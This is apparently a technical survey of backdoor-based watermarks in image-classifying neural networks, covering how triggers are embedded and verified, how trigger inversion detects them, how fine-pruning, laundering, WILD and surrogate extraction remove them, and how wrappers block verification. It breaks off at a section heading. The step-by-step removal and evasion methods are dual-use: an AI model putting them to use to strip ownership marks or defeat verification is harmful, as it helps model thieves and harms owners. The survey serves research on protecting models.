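# Defending neural network watermarks against backdoor detection, backdoor removal and surrogate models

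## How a secret behaviour marks a model, and how it can be found, removed or lost

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training the network on examples. Training takes a great deal of computing time, and collecting and cleaning the data takes a great deal of labour, but anyone who gets hold of the resulting file can copy it. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, mention malware and insiders as ways for a model to leak. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, worry about customers who buy a model and pass it on. A watermark gives the owner a way to recognise the model later on somebody else's server, and to persuade a third party that the likeness is no accident,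 though it does not stop the copying.

A common way for owners to watermark a network is to plant a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the network give a chosen answer to any input carrying a secret trigger and ordinary answers to all other inputs. Security researchers usually study backdoors as sabotage, for instance one that makes a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. A backdoor can also serve as a watermark because an independently trained model is unlikely to give the same wrong answers to the same odd inputs, so a model that does probably descends from the owner's. Networks have room for this extra rule because they typically have many more weights than their main task needs.

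A watermark in a model differs from the watermarks that some companies put into AI-generated text and pictures. Those travel with the output and identify the system that produced it, while a backdoor travels with the weights and identifies the model. The methods differ too. As Ngo and colleagues point out, an editor can write a mark directly into a photograph, but a network acquires its mark through training. (One scheme, DAWN, straddles the line: it leaves the weights alone and falsifies a small share of the answers to customers, so that anyone who trains a model on those answers trains the mark into it as well.)

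### Embedding and verification

Every watermarking scheme has two procedures, which *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) defines as functions. Embedding takes a secret key, a message and a model, and returns a marked model, also called the protected model. Verification takes the key and a suspect model, extracts any message it finds, and compares it with the original. For a backdoor watermark, the key is the trigger set, a secret collection of inputs and the answers the owner expects for them. Adi and colleagues used abstract images with random wrong labels, while Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary images stamped with a logo or a noise pattern.

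Shafieinejad and colleagues define this formally. Let f be the true labelling of inputs, T the set of trigger inputs and T_L(x) the owner's label for a trigger x, with T_L(x) ≠ f(x). A correctly marked model differs from f on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs, and from T_L on at most a share ε of the triggers. The owner marks a model by mixing the trigger set into the training data, or by training a finished model a little further on the triggers.

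To verify the watermark, the owner sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts how many of its answers are the expected ones. This needs only black-box access, meaning access to the model's answers. Other schemes write a message into the model's weights, and reading it requires white-box access, meaning access to those weights. A thief who runs the model behind a web service will not give the owner that access.

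A private count won't convince anyone else. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe what a judge would need. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the model and the trigger set, which hides both and prevents the owner from changing them later. The judge later opens the commitment and checks that both the owner's and the suspect's models give the expected answers, and that the owner's commitment predates any made by the suspect. Without this commitment, anyone could take a rival's finished model, search for inputs on which it errs, and present them as an old trigger set.

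### How many matches prove a copy

A model's watermark success rate is the share of trigger inputs on which it gives the expected secret answer. An unaltered copy of the protected model scores near 100%. A copy that a thief has altered may score much lower, so the owner needs a threshold above which the score counts as evidence of copying.

Suppose there are 100 triggers and ten classes. If the answers of an unmarked model (one trained independently, without the watermark) bear no relation to the owner's labels, each matches with probability 1/10. The number of matches then has a mean of 100 × 0.1 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, or 0.10 and 0.03 as shares of the trigger set. A one-sided 5% test puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean:

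0.10 + 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.149

A model that scores above 14.9% does better than about 95% of unmarked models would by luck. The bell-curve approximation sets this threshold slightly too low. Exact binomial sums give an unmarked model a 7% chance of 15 or more matches and a 4% chance of 16 or more, so a careful owner would require at least 16. A 5% chance of accusing an innocent developer is also high for a charge of theft. To reduce it below one in a million, the owner needs at least 28 matches.

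Even a threshold of 28 is low. If a thief damages the backdoor until only 30 of the 100 triggers work, the model's score would still occur by chance only about once in 40 million tries. Using more triggers lowers the required percentage further, and with 1,000 of them the threshold at the 5% significance level drops to 11.6%.

Shafieinejad and colleagues give a different verification rule. It counts the triggers that a suspect model gets wrong, subtracts |T|/|L| for chance (the number of triggers divided by the number of classes), and accepts the claim if the remainder is at most ε|T|. With 100 triggers, ten classes and ε at 5%, the rule allows 15 misses, so the model must match at least 85 triggers. A tampered copy that matches 60% fails this test but easily passes the statistical one. Whether an attack counts as having "removed" a watermark can therefore depend on the threshold used.

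The 10% chance rate is an assumption, and for some triggers it is a bad one. If all the triggers carry the same pattern and the same label, an unmarked model may well put them in one class, and if that is the owner's class, it matches nearly all of them. The matches are then not independent, and the calculation above doesn't hold. The threshold has to be measured on unmarked models instead. Lukas and colleagues did this with 30 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured thresholds of 15.04% and 14.85% for two schemes with out-of-place images as triggers, almost exactly the calculated figure, but 48.67% for a scheme with a noise pattern.

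A judge who sets the threshold at the highest score among several unmarked models will catch most thieves but accept some false claims against innocent developers. Setting it at the lowest score among known copies leads to fewer false claims but lets more thieves escape. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider an average of the two groups the most sensible choice in practice. Their main result is that a dishonest accuser can skip the backdoor and fill the trigger set with adversarial examples, inputs with small calculated changes that make a network err. Such changes often fool other networks trained for the same task, including ones trained later, so innocent models match the accuser's labels. The attack worked against every scheme they tested and against Amazon's Rekognition image service. A timestamp doesn't prevent it, because the accuser really did commit to the triggers first. *FIT-Print*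 (2025) reports the same weakness in model fingerprints, which identify a model by peculiarities it already has. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as reused ones did. Scores on unmarked models can therefore be used to estimate the risk of honest mistakes, but not of fraud unless the judge also examines how the accuser made the triggers.

### Two kinds of theft

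One kind of thief steals the model's weights. This white-box access lets the thief run the network and read or change any weight. The stolen copy starts with the protected model's full accuracy and its whole backdoor. This thief tends to lack data. Lukas and colleagues assume the thief has at most a third of the training data with labels, reasoning that someone with plenty of labelled data could train a model without stealing one.

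The other thief, who never sees the weights, sends inputs to the owner's service, collects the answers and trains a separate network, a surrogate model, to reproduce them. This procedure, called model extraction, requires the thief to find inputs, pay query fees and train the network. The owner never touched the surrogate's weights, so they contain the backdoor only if the training happened to reproduce it. The service may return soft labels, which give a probability for every class, or hard labels, which give only the top class. Soft labels provide more information per query because they also show how the protected model ranks the wrong classes. A thief with a stolen copy can also train a surrogate, using the copy as the teacher and paying no query fees.

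Ngo and colleagues note that licensed users can also wear the watermark away unintentionally, because they routinely train a purchased model further on their own data to fit it to their business.

### Finding the trigger

A thief who has the weights may first want to know whether the model has a watermark. The best-known tool for this is *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues built to protect users from sabotaged models. In an ownership dispute, the thief takes the role of their defender and the owner that of their attacker.

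Neural Cleanse is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a classifier label arbitrary photographs as cats normally requires changing a large part of each photograph. If a backdoor already makes it label any photograph with a small white square as a cat, a small change is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore computes, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign all inputs to that class, and looks for a class whose patch is suspiciously small. This kind of search is called trigger inversion.

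The patch has a pattern Δ, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it entirely). Applied to an image x, it produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and for a candidate class y the search minimises, over m and Δ and across a set of clean images,

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model's output, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model puts the patched images in class y. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours a small patch, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the model still puts more than 99% of the patched images in class y.

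This gives one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is abnormal, Wang and colleagues calculate the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the sizes' distances from that median. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 × MAD, where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. For example, if the median mask covers 60 pixels, the MAD is 10, and one class needs only 16 pixels, that class has an index of (60 − 16) / 14.826, or about 3.0. They flag any unusually small mask with an index above 2, which under the normal assumption is an outlier with more than 95% probability. People also quote one index for a whole model, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) defines as the index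 of the smallest mask.

The index was above 3 for six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. That search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, so a thief could easily run it. The recovered patch doesn't have to resemble the real trigger. For one model it was less than a tenth of the original's size and sat elsewhere in the image, yet it activated the same internal neurons. With this patch, a thief can stamp it on ordinary images, label them correctly, and train the model on them until the patch stops working.

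The method depends on the trigger being a patch. A fixed set of unrelated pictures, each with its own arbitrary label, has no common pattern to find, and Shafieinejad and colleagues object that the method only works for triggers confined to a fairly small area of the image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck in a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find, or can find a small patch for a class with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one recovered "trigger" for the class airplane looked like an actual airplane, which an airplane classifier should respond to. An index above 2 is therefore a reason to suspect a backdoor but does not prove there is one, and a model with an index below 2 may still have one.

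### Removing the backdoor from the weights

The thief can also skip detection and try to remove any watermark the copy might have. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on ordinary, correctly labelled data at a low learning rate. The thief may update all the layers or only the last, and may first reset the last layer to random values. The thief can also prune the network, which deletes single weights or whole neurons.

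Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why each of these can fail alone. They reproduced backdoors, again as sabotage, in models that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, and confirmed an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons which are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. Their pruning method therefore runs clean data through the model, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activity, and deletes them starting with the least active. The first deletions change nothing, because no input uses those neurons. The next ones remove the neurons that only the trigger uses, which disables the backdoor while accuracy holds. Pruning stops when further deletions start to reduce accuracy on the main task.

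Fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor in place because the backdoor neurons are inactive on clean data. Gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the error on the training data, so the backdoor neurons may not change at all. Fine-pruning prunes the network first and then fine-tunes what is left. The table gives the success rate of the backdoor under each treatment.

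| Task | Untouched | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning cost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and took minutes. (The traffic-sign backdoor counted any wrong answer as a success, so its figures run high.)

If the digit backdoor were a watermark, the fine-tuned copy's 43.5% success rate on the trigger would still identify it as stolen. The pruned copy's 13% falls just below the 14.9% threshold, but that threshold assumes an unmarked model answers at random. The trigger was noise that made the model read each digit as the next one up, and an unmarked model shown a noisy "three" would probably still answer "three". It would answer "four" far less than 10% of the time, so a threshold measured on unmarked models would be lower, and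 13% might well count as evidence. Only fine-pruning clearly removes the watermark.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then designed a backdoor to withstand pruning. They pruned the silent neurons first, trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and put the deleted ones back as decoys. This made pruning nearly useless. On faces, accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. This suggests a design for owners, since it shows that the secret behaviour and the main task can share the same neurons. Sharing neurons should also let fine-tuning on clean data weaken the backdoor. For traffic signs, fine-tuning alone did reduce the backdoor's success rate to 42%. On spoken digits, however, the success rate after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor, so silent neurons cannot fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. Fine-pruning still reduced the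 digit backdoor's success rate to zero.

### Training a surrogate

The remaining type of attack does not reuse the protected model's weights. In plain retraining, the thief trains a new, randomly initialized network on the soft labels that the protected model gives to inputs from the same field.

Distillation is an older technique for compressing a large "teacher" network into a small "student", and it works on the teacher's raw scores, the numbers a that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. The student minimises

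λ₁ · CE(y_true, y_S) + λ₂ · CE(y_S^τ, y_T^τ), with y_T^τ = softmax(a / τ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, y_S and y_T are the student's and the teacher's answers, and τ is a number called the temperature. Raising it flattens the teacher's answer. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1% at τ = 1, but 52%, 29% and 19% at τ = 5, and the student then learns much more about how the teacher ranks the losing classes. Since a service normally returns no raw scores, distillation in this strict sense suits a thief who already has the weights.

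*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes a thief who does not know the protected model's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean. The thief queries the model with many unrelated pictures, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a network to match them. One target model distinguished 200 bird species and another graded diabetic eye disease. The query pictures came from general collections such as ImageNet, whose categories covered 1% of the bird classes and none of the eye-disease grades. Randomly chosen pictures from these collections were enough to train a surrogate that performed well, even with a different architecture. A refined version of the attack picks the next queries using a reward that favours pictures on which the protected model is confident, a good spread of classes, and pictures on which the surrogate still disagrees with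 the protected model. About $30 of queries to a commercial image-analysis service was enough to make a reasonable copy of its model.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the Knockoff Nets attack assumes the service returns the full list of probabilities and the thief can start from a publicly available pre-trained network. Neither assumption is unusual, and the attack was still one of the two extraction attacks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

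These procedures can lose the watermark even though none of them targets it. The surrogate learns from the protected model's answers to the thief's inputs, which contain no triggers. If the backdoor sits in neurons that activate only on triggers, their inactivity on other inputs protects it from fine-tuning, but also means that the answers carry hardly any trace of it. Nothing in the training then pushes the surrogate towards the owner's secret labels, so the backdoor isn't copied.

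### What a scheme has to do at once

Lukas and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues draw up similar lists of requirements. Both include how long a message the mark can hold and how much computation it takes, which matter less when the only question is whether a model is a copy. For that question there are four:

- The protected model does its ordinary work about as well as it would without the watermark.
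- Stolen copies and surrogates keep a success rate above the threshold for as long as they remain accurate enough to be worth stealing.
- Unmarked models stay below the threshold, so that false claims are rare.
- Nobody without the trigger set can tell that the model has a watermark, let alone reconstruct the triggers.

Each requirement is easy to satisfy if one gives up the others. Lukas and colleagues observe that a verification procedure which always reports a match is perfectly robust, but it would also identify every model as the owner's. Leaving out the watermark gives perfect secrecy. A trigger that helps with one requirement tends to hurt another. Trigger inversion can find a single pattern with a single target class, and such a pattern can also raise the scores of unmarked models. Unrelated pictures with random labels avoid both problems, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that what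 a network learns from them is separate from its main task, and that compression or any other transfer of knowledge to a new model easily removes it.

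## Mislabelled trigger images and the first removal attacks

Researchers have most often attacked two backdoor watermarks, both from 2018. Both methods train a network on its ordinary data and on trigger inputs with deliberately wrong labels, but they choose the triggers differently.

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and gave each a randomly chosen class label, such as "automobile". They added two of these trigger images to every training batch, either from the start of training or while training a finished model further. With both methods, the network learned the assigned labels of all 100 triggers and lost no accuracy. It classified about 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked model, which gave the assigned label for only 7 of the triggers. Anyone who knows a trigger can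 train the model to stop giving its assigned label, but because the images and labels are random, an owner who reveals some triggers in a dispute reveals nothing about the rest.

Zhang, Molloy and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, made triggers by adding text or a fixed noise pattern to ordinary training images, or by using pictures from an unrelated collection, such as handwritten digits for a classifier of photographs. All the triggers in a set share one label. With text or noise, the owner can make new triggers at any time by applying the pattern to more images, whereas each abstract image provides only one trigger.

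IBM developed and promoted this second scheme. Marc Stoecklin, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that there was now, for the first time, a robust way to prove that someone had stolen a model (*IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*). IBM received a US patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues), in November 2021. By then several research groups had published ways to remove watermarks of this kind.

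### The tests behind the claims

Adi and colleagues support their scheme with a proof and experiments. The proof depends on a property they call persistency. Suppose a thief has a procedure that turns the protected model into an accurate model without the backdoor in time t. The backdoor is persistent if the same procedure would also turn any other model, even an untrained one, into an accurate model in time t. Removing the watermark would then take as long as training a model from scratch. They prove that no efficient thief can remove the watermark if the backdoor is persistent and the commitment scheme is secure. But they assume persistency rather than prove it, so the evidence for real networks comes from the experiments.

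In those experiments, the thief fine-tuned the stolen copy with as many examples and for as many epochs (passes through the data) as the owner used in training. Adi and colleagues updated either the last layer or all layers, with and without first resetting the last layer to random values. Models trained on the triggers from the start kept nearly all of them in every case. Models that learned the triggers after their initial training kept fewer. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, these models lost most of the triggers when the thief reset the last layer and retrained the whole network.

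They also simulated a rival embedding a second set of 100 triggers in a protected model. After fine-tuning, the original triggers still worked and the rival's had largely faded, which would help a judge decide whose watermark came first. In another test, they retrained the models for a different task. After 20 epochs on STL-10, another photograph dataset, a CIFAR-10 model still matched 72 of its 100 triggers and a CIFAR-100 model matched 62. A model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet matched only 24 after retraining on CIFAR-10, but its unmarked counterpart matched none. But to measure this, they had to restore the model's original output layer, which an owner with only black-box access could not do.

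The thief in these tests had plenty of data but changed the weights in small steps. Every fine-tuning run used the last learning rate from training, which was far below the starting value. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and raising it can remove many more triggers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) later tested this in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, using REFIT, an earlier removal method that fine-tunes the model while a penalty protects its ordinary accuracy. They ran it on a CIFAR-10 model with 100 unrelated trigger images and gave the thief a tenth of the training data. Accuracy before the attack was 91.7%. At a learning rate of 0.001, all 100 triggers survived and accuracy fell to 89.0%. At 0.003, 68 survived and accuracy was 87.7%. At 0.005, 41 survived and accuracy was 86.5%.

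Zhang and colleagues tested pruning, and *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) reproduces their figures. With 90% of the network pruned, all three kinds of trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the text triggers kept a success rate of 99%, but the noise triggers fell to 65% and the unrelated pictures to 11%, which is about chance. Pruning this heavily also cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from about 78% to between 59% and 65%. The watermark was therefore safe only as long as nobody found a way to remove it that did less damage to the model.

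### Removing the watermark

In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues found a removal attack that does not change the protected model's weights. They split each training set in half between the owner and the thief. The thief sent its half, without labels, to the protected model and trained a new network on the outputs. On MNIST, the watermark success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 8.5% and 9.6%, depending on the kind of trigger, and accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

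Zhang and colleagues had argued that such an attack would need too many queries, citing an estimate of 100 per weight, or over 100 million for a network with more than a million weights. Shafieinejad and colleagues used only 20,000 to 30,000, since a surrogate has to agree with the protected model on ordinary inputs but need not recover its weights. The attack saves the thief the work of labelling data, but not computing time. On CIFAR-10 it took 158 to 244 minutes, against 112 to 178 for training the protected model. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the inputs as public data, but in the experiment they came from the same collection as the owner's, which is better data than most thieves could find.

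Their white-box attack starts from the stolen weights. It first trains the copy with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks them towards zero, destroys the watermark and slightly lowers accuracy. It then fine-tunes the copy, again on the protected model's outputs, to recover the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with abstract images, the white-box attack took 33 minutes to reach the accuracy that the black-box attack, which starts from random weights, reached in 158. This directly challenges persistency, because the stolen weights saved the thief most of the time. However, the comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because Shafieinejad and colleagues used the watermark success rate to decide when to stop the first stage, and a thief without the trigger set cannot measure that rate.

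Aiken, Kim and Woo considered a thief with very little data. They objected that earlier tests had given the thief so much that stealing was pointless: the MNIST test images alone are enough to train a digit classifier with over 90% accuracy. In most of their experiments the thief has the weights and 0.6% of the training set, a few dozen labelled images per class. Their attack, which they call laundering, has three steps:

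1. Use trigger inversion to compute a patch that pushes images into a given class, and stamp it on the thief's clean images.
2. Run the clean and the stamped images through the network and compute each neuron's average activation on both. If the average on stamped images exceeds the average on clean ones by more than a set threshold, reset the neuron's incoming weights to zero. In convolutional layers, reset the whole channel.
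3. Retrain the network on the clean images and on the stamped images with their correct labels.

An unrelated picture has no correct label, so the thief also trains the network to put the bare patches in the class that seems least likely to be the one the owner chose. The attack can work even when the reconstruction is poor. For a text watermark, the recovered patch looked nothing like the text, but it was close enough to what the network had learned. The thief doesn't need to find out whether a model has a watermark, and simply runs the attack on every stolen model.

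Liu, Li and colleagues avoid reconstructing triggers. They reason that most triggers cover up part of an image, so a model that ignores such obstructions should ignore the triggers as well. Their method, WILD, makes ten copies of each clean image, fills a random rectangle in each copy with noise, and fine-tunes the stolen model on the copies with their correct labels. By itself this didn't remove the watermarks reliably, so they added a second term to the loss:

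L = L_aug + β · D(G(clean), G(aug))

L_aug is the classification loss on the obstructed images. G gives the representations after the last convolutional layer, D measures the distance between the representations of clean and obstructed images, and β weights this distance term. Minimising L makes the network represent an obstructed dog much as it represents an unobstructed one, before the final layers classify it.

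The following table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The WILD results are for the version that measures D with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The last column gives the highest score that Aiken, Kim and Woo observed for an unmarked model.

| Attack and thief's data | Trigger | Accuracy | Watermark success rate | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
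| Shafieinejad and colleagues, black-box, unlabelled images equal to the owner's training set | Text | down by at most 3.7 points | ~100% → 8.1% | not reported |
| | Noise | down by at most 3.7 points | ~100% → 3.4% | not reported |
| | Abstract images | down by at most 3.7 points | ~100% → 20% | not reported |
| Aiken and colleagues, white-box, 0.6% of the training set | Text | 90.2% → 87.7% | 100% → 1.4% | 5% |
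| | Noise | 89.0% → 84.1% | 100% → 0.5% | 4% |
| | Unrelated pictures | 89.8% → 85.3% | 99.9% → 16% | 52% |
| The same, 10.8% of the training set | Abstract images, learned from the start | 91.9% → 84.7% | 100% → 7% | 12% |
| | Abstract images, learned afterwards | 91.6% → 88.3% | 100% → 7% | 12% |
| Liu, Li and colleagues, white-box, 20% of the training set | Stamped square | 91.3% → 89.8% | 99.4% → 8.0% | not reported |
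| | Noise | 90.6% → 90.5% | 100% → 1.4% | not reported |
| | Unrelated pictures | 91.7% → 88.9% | 100% → 16% | not reported |

Text and noise triggers clearly fail, but the other results are harder to interpret. Shafieinejad and colleagues call their removal complete, but an owner could still use a surrogate that matches 20 of 100 randomly labelled images as weak evidence, because an unmarked model would match that many by luck only about once in 500 tries. The 16% that Aiken, Kim and Woo report for unrelated pictures is not comparable. Their triggers were all handwritten 1s labelled "airplane", and an unmarked model put up to 52% of them in that class at some point in its training. A judge would have to set the threshold above 52%, so the watermark was poor evidence even before the attack.

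A shortage of data limits the attacks. With one image per class, laundering failed on CIFAR-10. With 10% of the training set, the stamped square still had a success rate of 48% after the version of WILD in the table, and 97% after a version with a different distance measure. Repeating the laundering helps little, and Aiken, Kim and Woo advise thieves to stop after three rounds because further rounds mainly reduce accuracy. They argue that a thief can accept some loss, since a laundered model is worthless only if it does worse than one trained from scratch on the thief's own data. By that standard, a copy with 85% accuracy is well worth having for a thief with 30 images per class.

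### Why ordinary data can overwrite the watermark

These attacks work very differently, but they exploit the same weakness. Learning to recognise photographs of dogs doesn't help a network learn to label a certain abstract image "automobile". The network has to memorise the trigger set's labels separately, and it can later lose those labels without getting worse at recognising dogs.

A surrogate is never trained on the triggers, so it cannot memorise them. A stolen copy already contains the backdoor, and gentle fine-tuning on clean data barely changes the weights that hold it, which probably explains why the watermarks did so well in the 2018 tests. The later attacks all disturb those weights in other ways. A penalty on large weights pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Training on the thief's data counteracts this pull for weights the main task needs, but not for those that serve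 only the triggers. Laundering finds neurons that respond to the trigger and resets them. WILD trains the model on correctly labelled, obstructed images that activate some of the same pathways as the triggers.

Laundering the abstract-image watermark lowered accuracy by about 7 points when the network had learned the triggers from the start of training, and by about 3 when it had learned them afterwards. Adi and colleagues had noticed that fine-tuning sometimes improved a model's score on triggers learned from the start, and they suggested that the network had stored them close to its ordinary training data. If so, removing triggers that share more of the network with the main task lowers accuracy more. Later schemes deliberately increase this sharing through entanglement.

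The explanation is less complete for the laundering of abstract images, which have no common pattern for trigger inversion to recover. Aiken, Kim and Woo reset neurons only in the second half of that network, reset its normalisation layers too, and used 18 times as much data as elsewhere. The resetting and retraining may have removed the watermark with little help from the reconstructed patches.

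### Testing whether a model has a watermark

Shafieinejad and colleagues also built a detection test that learns from examples instead of searching for a patch. They trained many models for the same task, some with a watermark and some without, and described each by its first layer's weights and biases and the average activation of every layer on ordinary inputs. They then trained a small two-layer network to tell the watermarked models from the others.

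On MNIST, the classifier made no errors. For text watermarks, it was trained on 294 models and correctly classified all 33 held-out models. For noise watermarks, 113 models were enough. Even the average first-layer weights and biases differed visibly between watermarked and unmarked models. That may be partly because these schemes changed the training data substantially, with a tenth of the images carrying the pattern and all of those sharing one label. Shafieinejad and colleagues say that the test also works for abstract images, but they report no results for them. Abstract-image watermarks add only 100 images to the training data, so they should leave a fainter trace.

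The main obstacle is that the thief has to train hundreds of accurate models to examine one stolen model, and somebody who can do that has little need to steal. An MNIST model takes about three minutes to train. At the speed of Shafieinejad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, training as many models as they used for text watermarks would occupy the same machine for about five weeks. They suggest that a third party could train the detector once and offer it to thieves as a service. A thief could also use the detector to decide when to stop an attack, which their own white-box attack had no way to determine.

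### Blocking triggers before they reach the model

A thief who runs a stolen model behind a web service can leave the watermark in place and try to keep the owner from detecting it. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, proposed two methods. In the first, the thief steals several models for the same task and returns the majority's answer, which outvotes a backdoor that only one of them contains. In the second, the thief trains a detector that returns a random class when an input looks like a trigger. Shafieinejad and colleagues object that the voting method requires the thief to steal several models and keep them all running.

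Puah, Ngo and colleagues (*BlockDoor*, 2024) developed the detector into a wrapper around the stolen copy, with a separate component for each of three types of trigger. They assume the thief has a third of the training data. For triggers that carry adversarial noise, one network detects the noise and another restores the original image before it reaches the model. For pictures from another collection, a network learns to distinguish them from the model's usual inputs, and the wrapper returns a random label for them. The third type, an ordinary image with a random label, looks like any other input. For these, the wrapper predicts the true label by extracting features with a partly trained network and classifying them with a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier.

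| Trigger | Accuracy without → with wrapper | Watermark success rate with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 84.9% → 84.8% | 12% |
| Foreign pictures, detector trained on similar ones | 85.9% → 79.8% | 12% |
| Foreign pictures, detector not trained on similar ones | 85.9% → 77.9% | 83% |
| Ordinary images, random labels (wrapper trained on CIFAR-10) | 85.3% → 64.5% | 2% |
| Ordinary images, random labels (wrapper trained on CINIC-10, a larger collection) | 85.3% → 71.1% | 7% |

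Puah and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 98% in the watermark's success for a loss of less than 1% in accuracy, but the two figures come from different triggers. Only adversarial noise can be blocked with so little loss of accuracy, and the noise in that test came from a simple published method that a detector can easily learn to recognise. When the triggers are randomly labelled ordinary images, the wrapper lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. The support vector machine was right 78% of the time in cross-validation, so a thief might do better to offer customers that classifier instead of the stolen model.

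The result for foreign pictures is the most relevant one to Adi and colleagues' abstract images. In that test, the triggers came from CIFAR-100, and 83% of them still worked when the detector had seen no CIFAR-100 pictures in training. An owner who keeps the source of the triggers secret therefore has a good chance of getting them past such a wrapper. The wrapper also leaves the stolen weights unchanged, so an investigator who obtains the model can run the triggers on it directly.

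## Watermarks designed to pass backdoor detectors

The 2018 schemes let an owner train a watermark into a finished model, and a thief can use the same procedure to add another. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, call this piracy. They gave a simulated thief 5,000 training images and ten passes through them (one pass for a face recogniser). On four image tasks, the thief's triggers then worked at least 93% of the time under Adi and colleagues' scheme and always under Zhang and colleagues', while accuracy fell by no more than three points. Adi and colleagues had found that a rival's triggers fade under fine-tuning while the owner's survive. Li and colleagues repeated that test and found the opposite on three of the tasks, where after fine-tuning the thief's triggers worked 82% of the time on average and the owner's 57%. The model's behaviour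 could not settle whose watermark came first, though a dated commitment still could.

Their own scheme embeds the watermark from the first training step. They designed it to resist piracy, but its triggers also lie outside the range that backdoor detectors normally search.

### One pattern to ignore and one to obey

The watermark is a small block of pixels, 6 × 6 in the image experiments, each black or white according to a string of 36 bits. Stamping the block on an image sets the image pixels under its white pixels to a number λ and those under its black pixels to −λ. Li and colleagues set λ to 2,000, while their images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so no genuine picture contains such values.

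Call the pattern p, and let inv(p) be the same block with black and white exchanged. For every image x with true class y, the model F has to satisfy two rules:

F(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = y (the null embedding)

F(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ]) = y_W (the true embedding)

Here ⊕ stands for stamping and y_W is the owner's secret class. The true embedding is an ordinary backdoor. The null embedding requires the model to go on recognising a frog as a frog after 36 of its pixels have jumped to 2,000 or −2,000. It isn't enough by itself, because some unmarked models also ignore certain parts of the image. The owner starts from random weights and minimises

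ℓ(x, y) + α · ℓ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ], y_W) + β · ℓ(x ⊕ [p, λ], y)

where ℓ is the classification loss and α and β set the weight of the two embeddings. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 85.6%, and the other five tasks lost less or nothing.

The owner derives the pattern from a signature instead of choosing it freely. She uses her private key to sign a string containing her name and the date. Hash functions, which scramble the signature in a fixed way, then turn it into the 36 bits, the block's position and the secret class. In a dispute, a trusted authority checks the signature against her public key, recomputes the pattern and measures how often the model's output follows each rule. Both rates must exceed 80%. No unmarked model passed when tested with 1,000 random patterns per task.

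Li and colleagues argue that a forger would have to break the signature or reverse the hash. However, the scheme keeps only a small part of the hash. The digit recogniser has 2³⁶ × 22² × 10, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible watermarks, which is a lot to search, but their model of human activity, which uses a 3 × 3 block, has only about 240,000. A pirate could sign that many strings, each with a different date, and test the resulting patterns on the stolen copy until one worked.

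A thief could also evade the 80% threshold by letting the model's accuracy fall below 80%, even with the backdoor intact. The null embedding's success rate includes only images that the model also classifies correctly without the stamp, so it can never exceed the model's ordinary accuracy, which averaged 84.1% for the CIFAR-10 models. The owner could fix this with a lower threshold, since patterns that nobody had embedded scored close to chance.

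### Why a second watermark is hard to add

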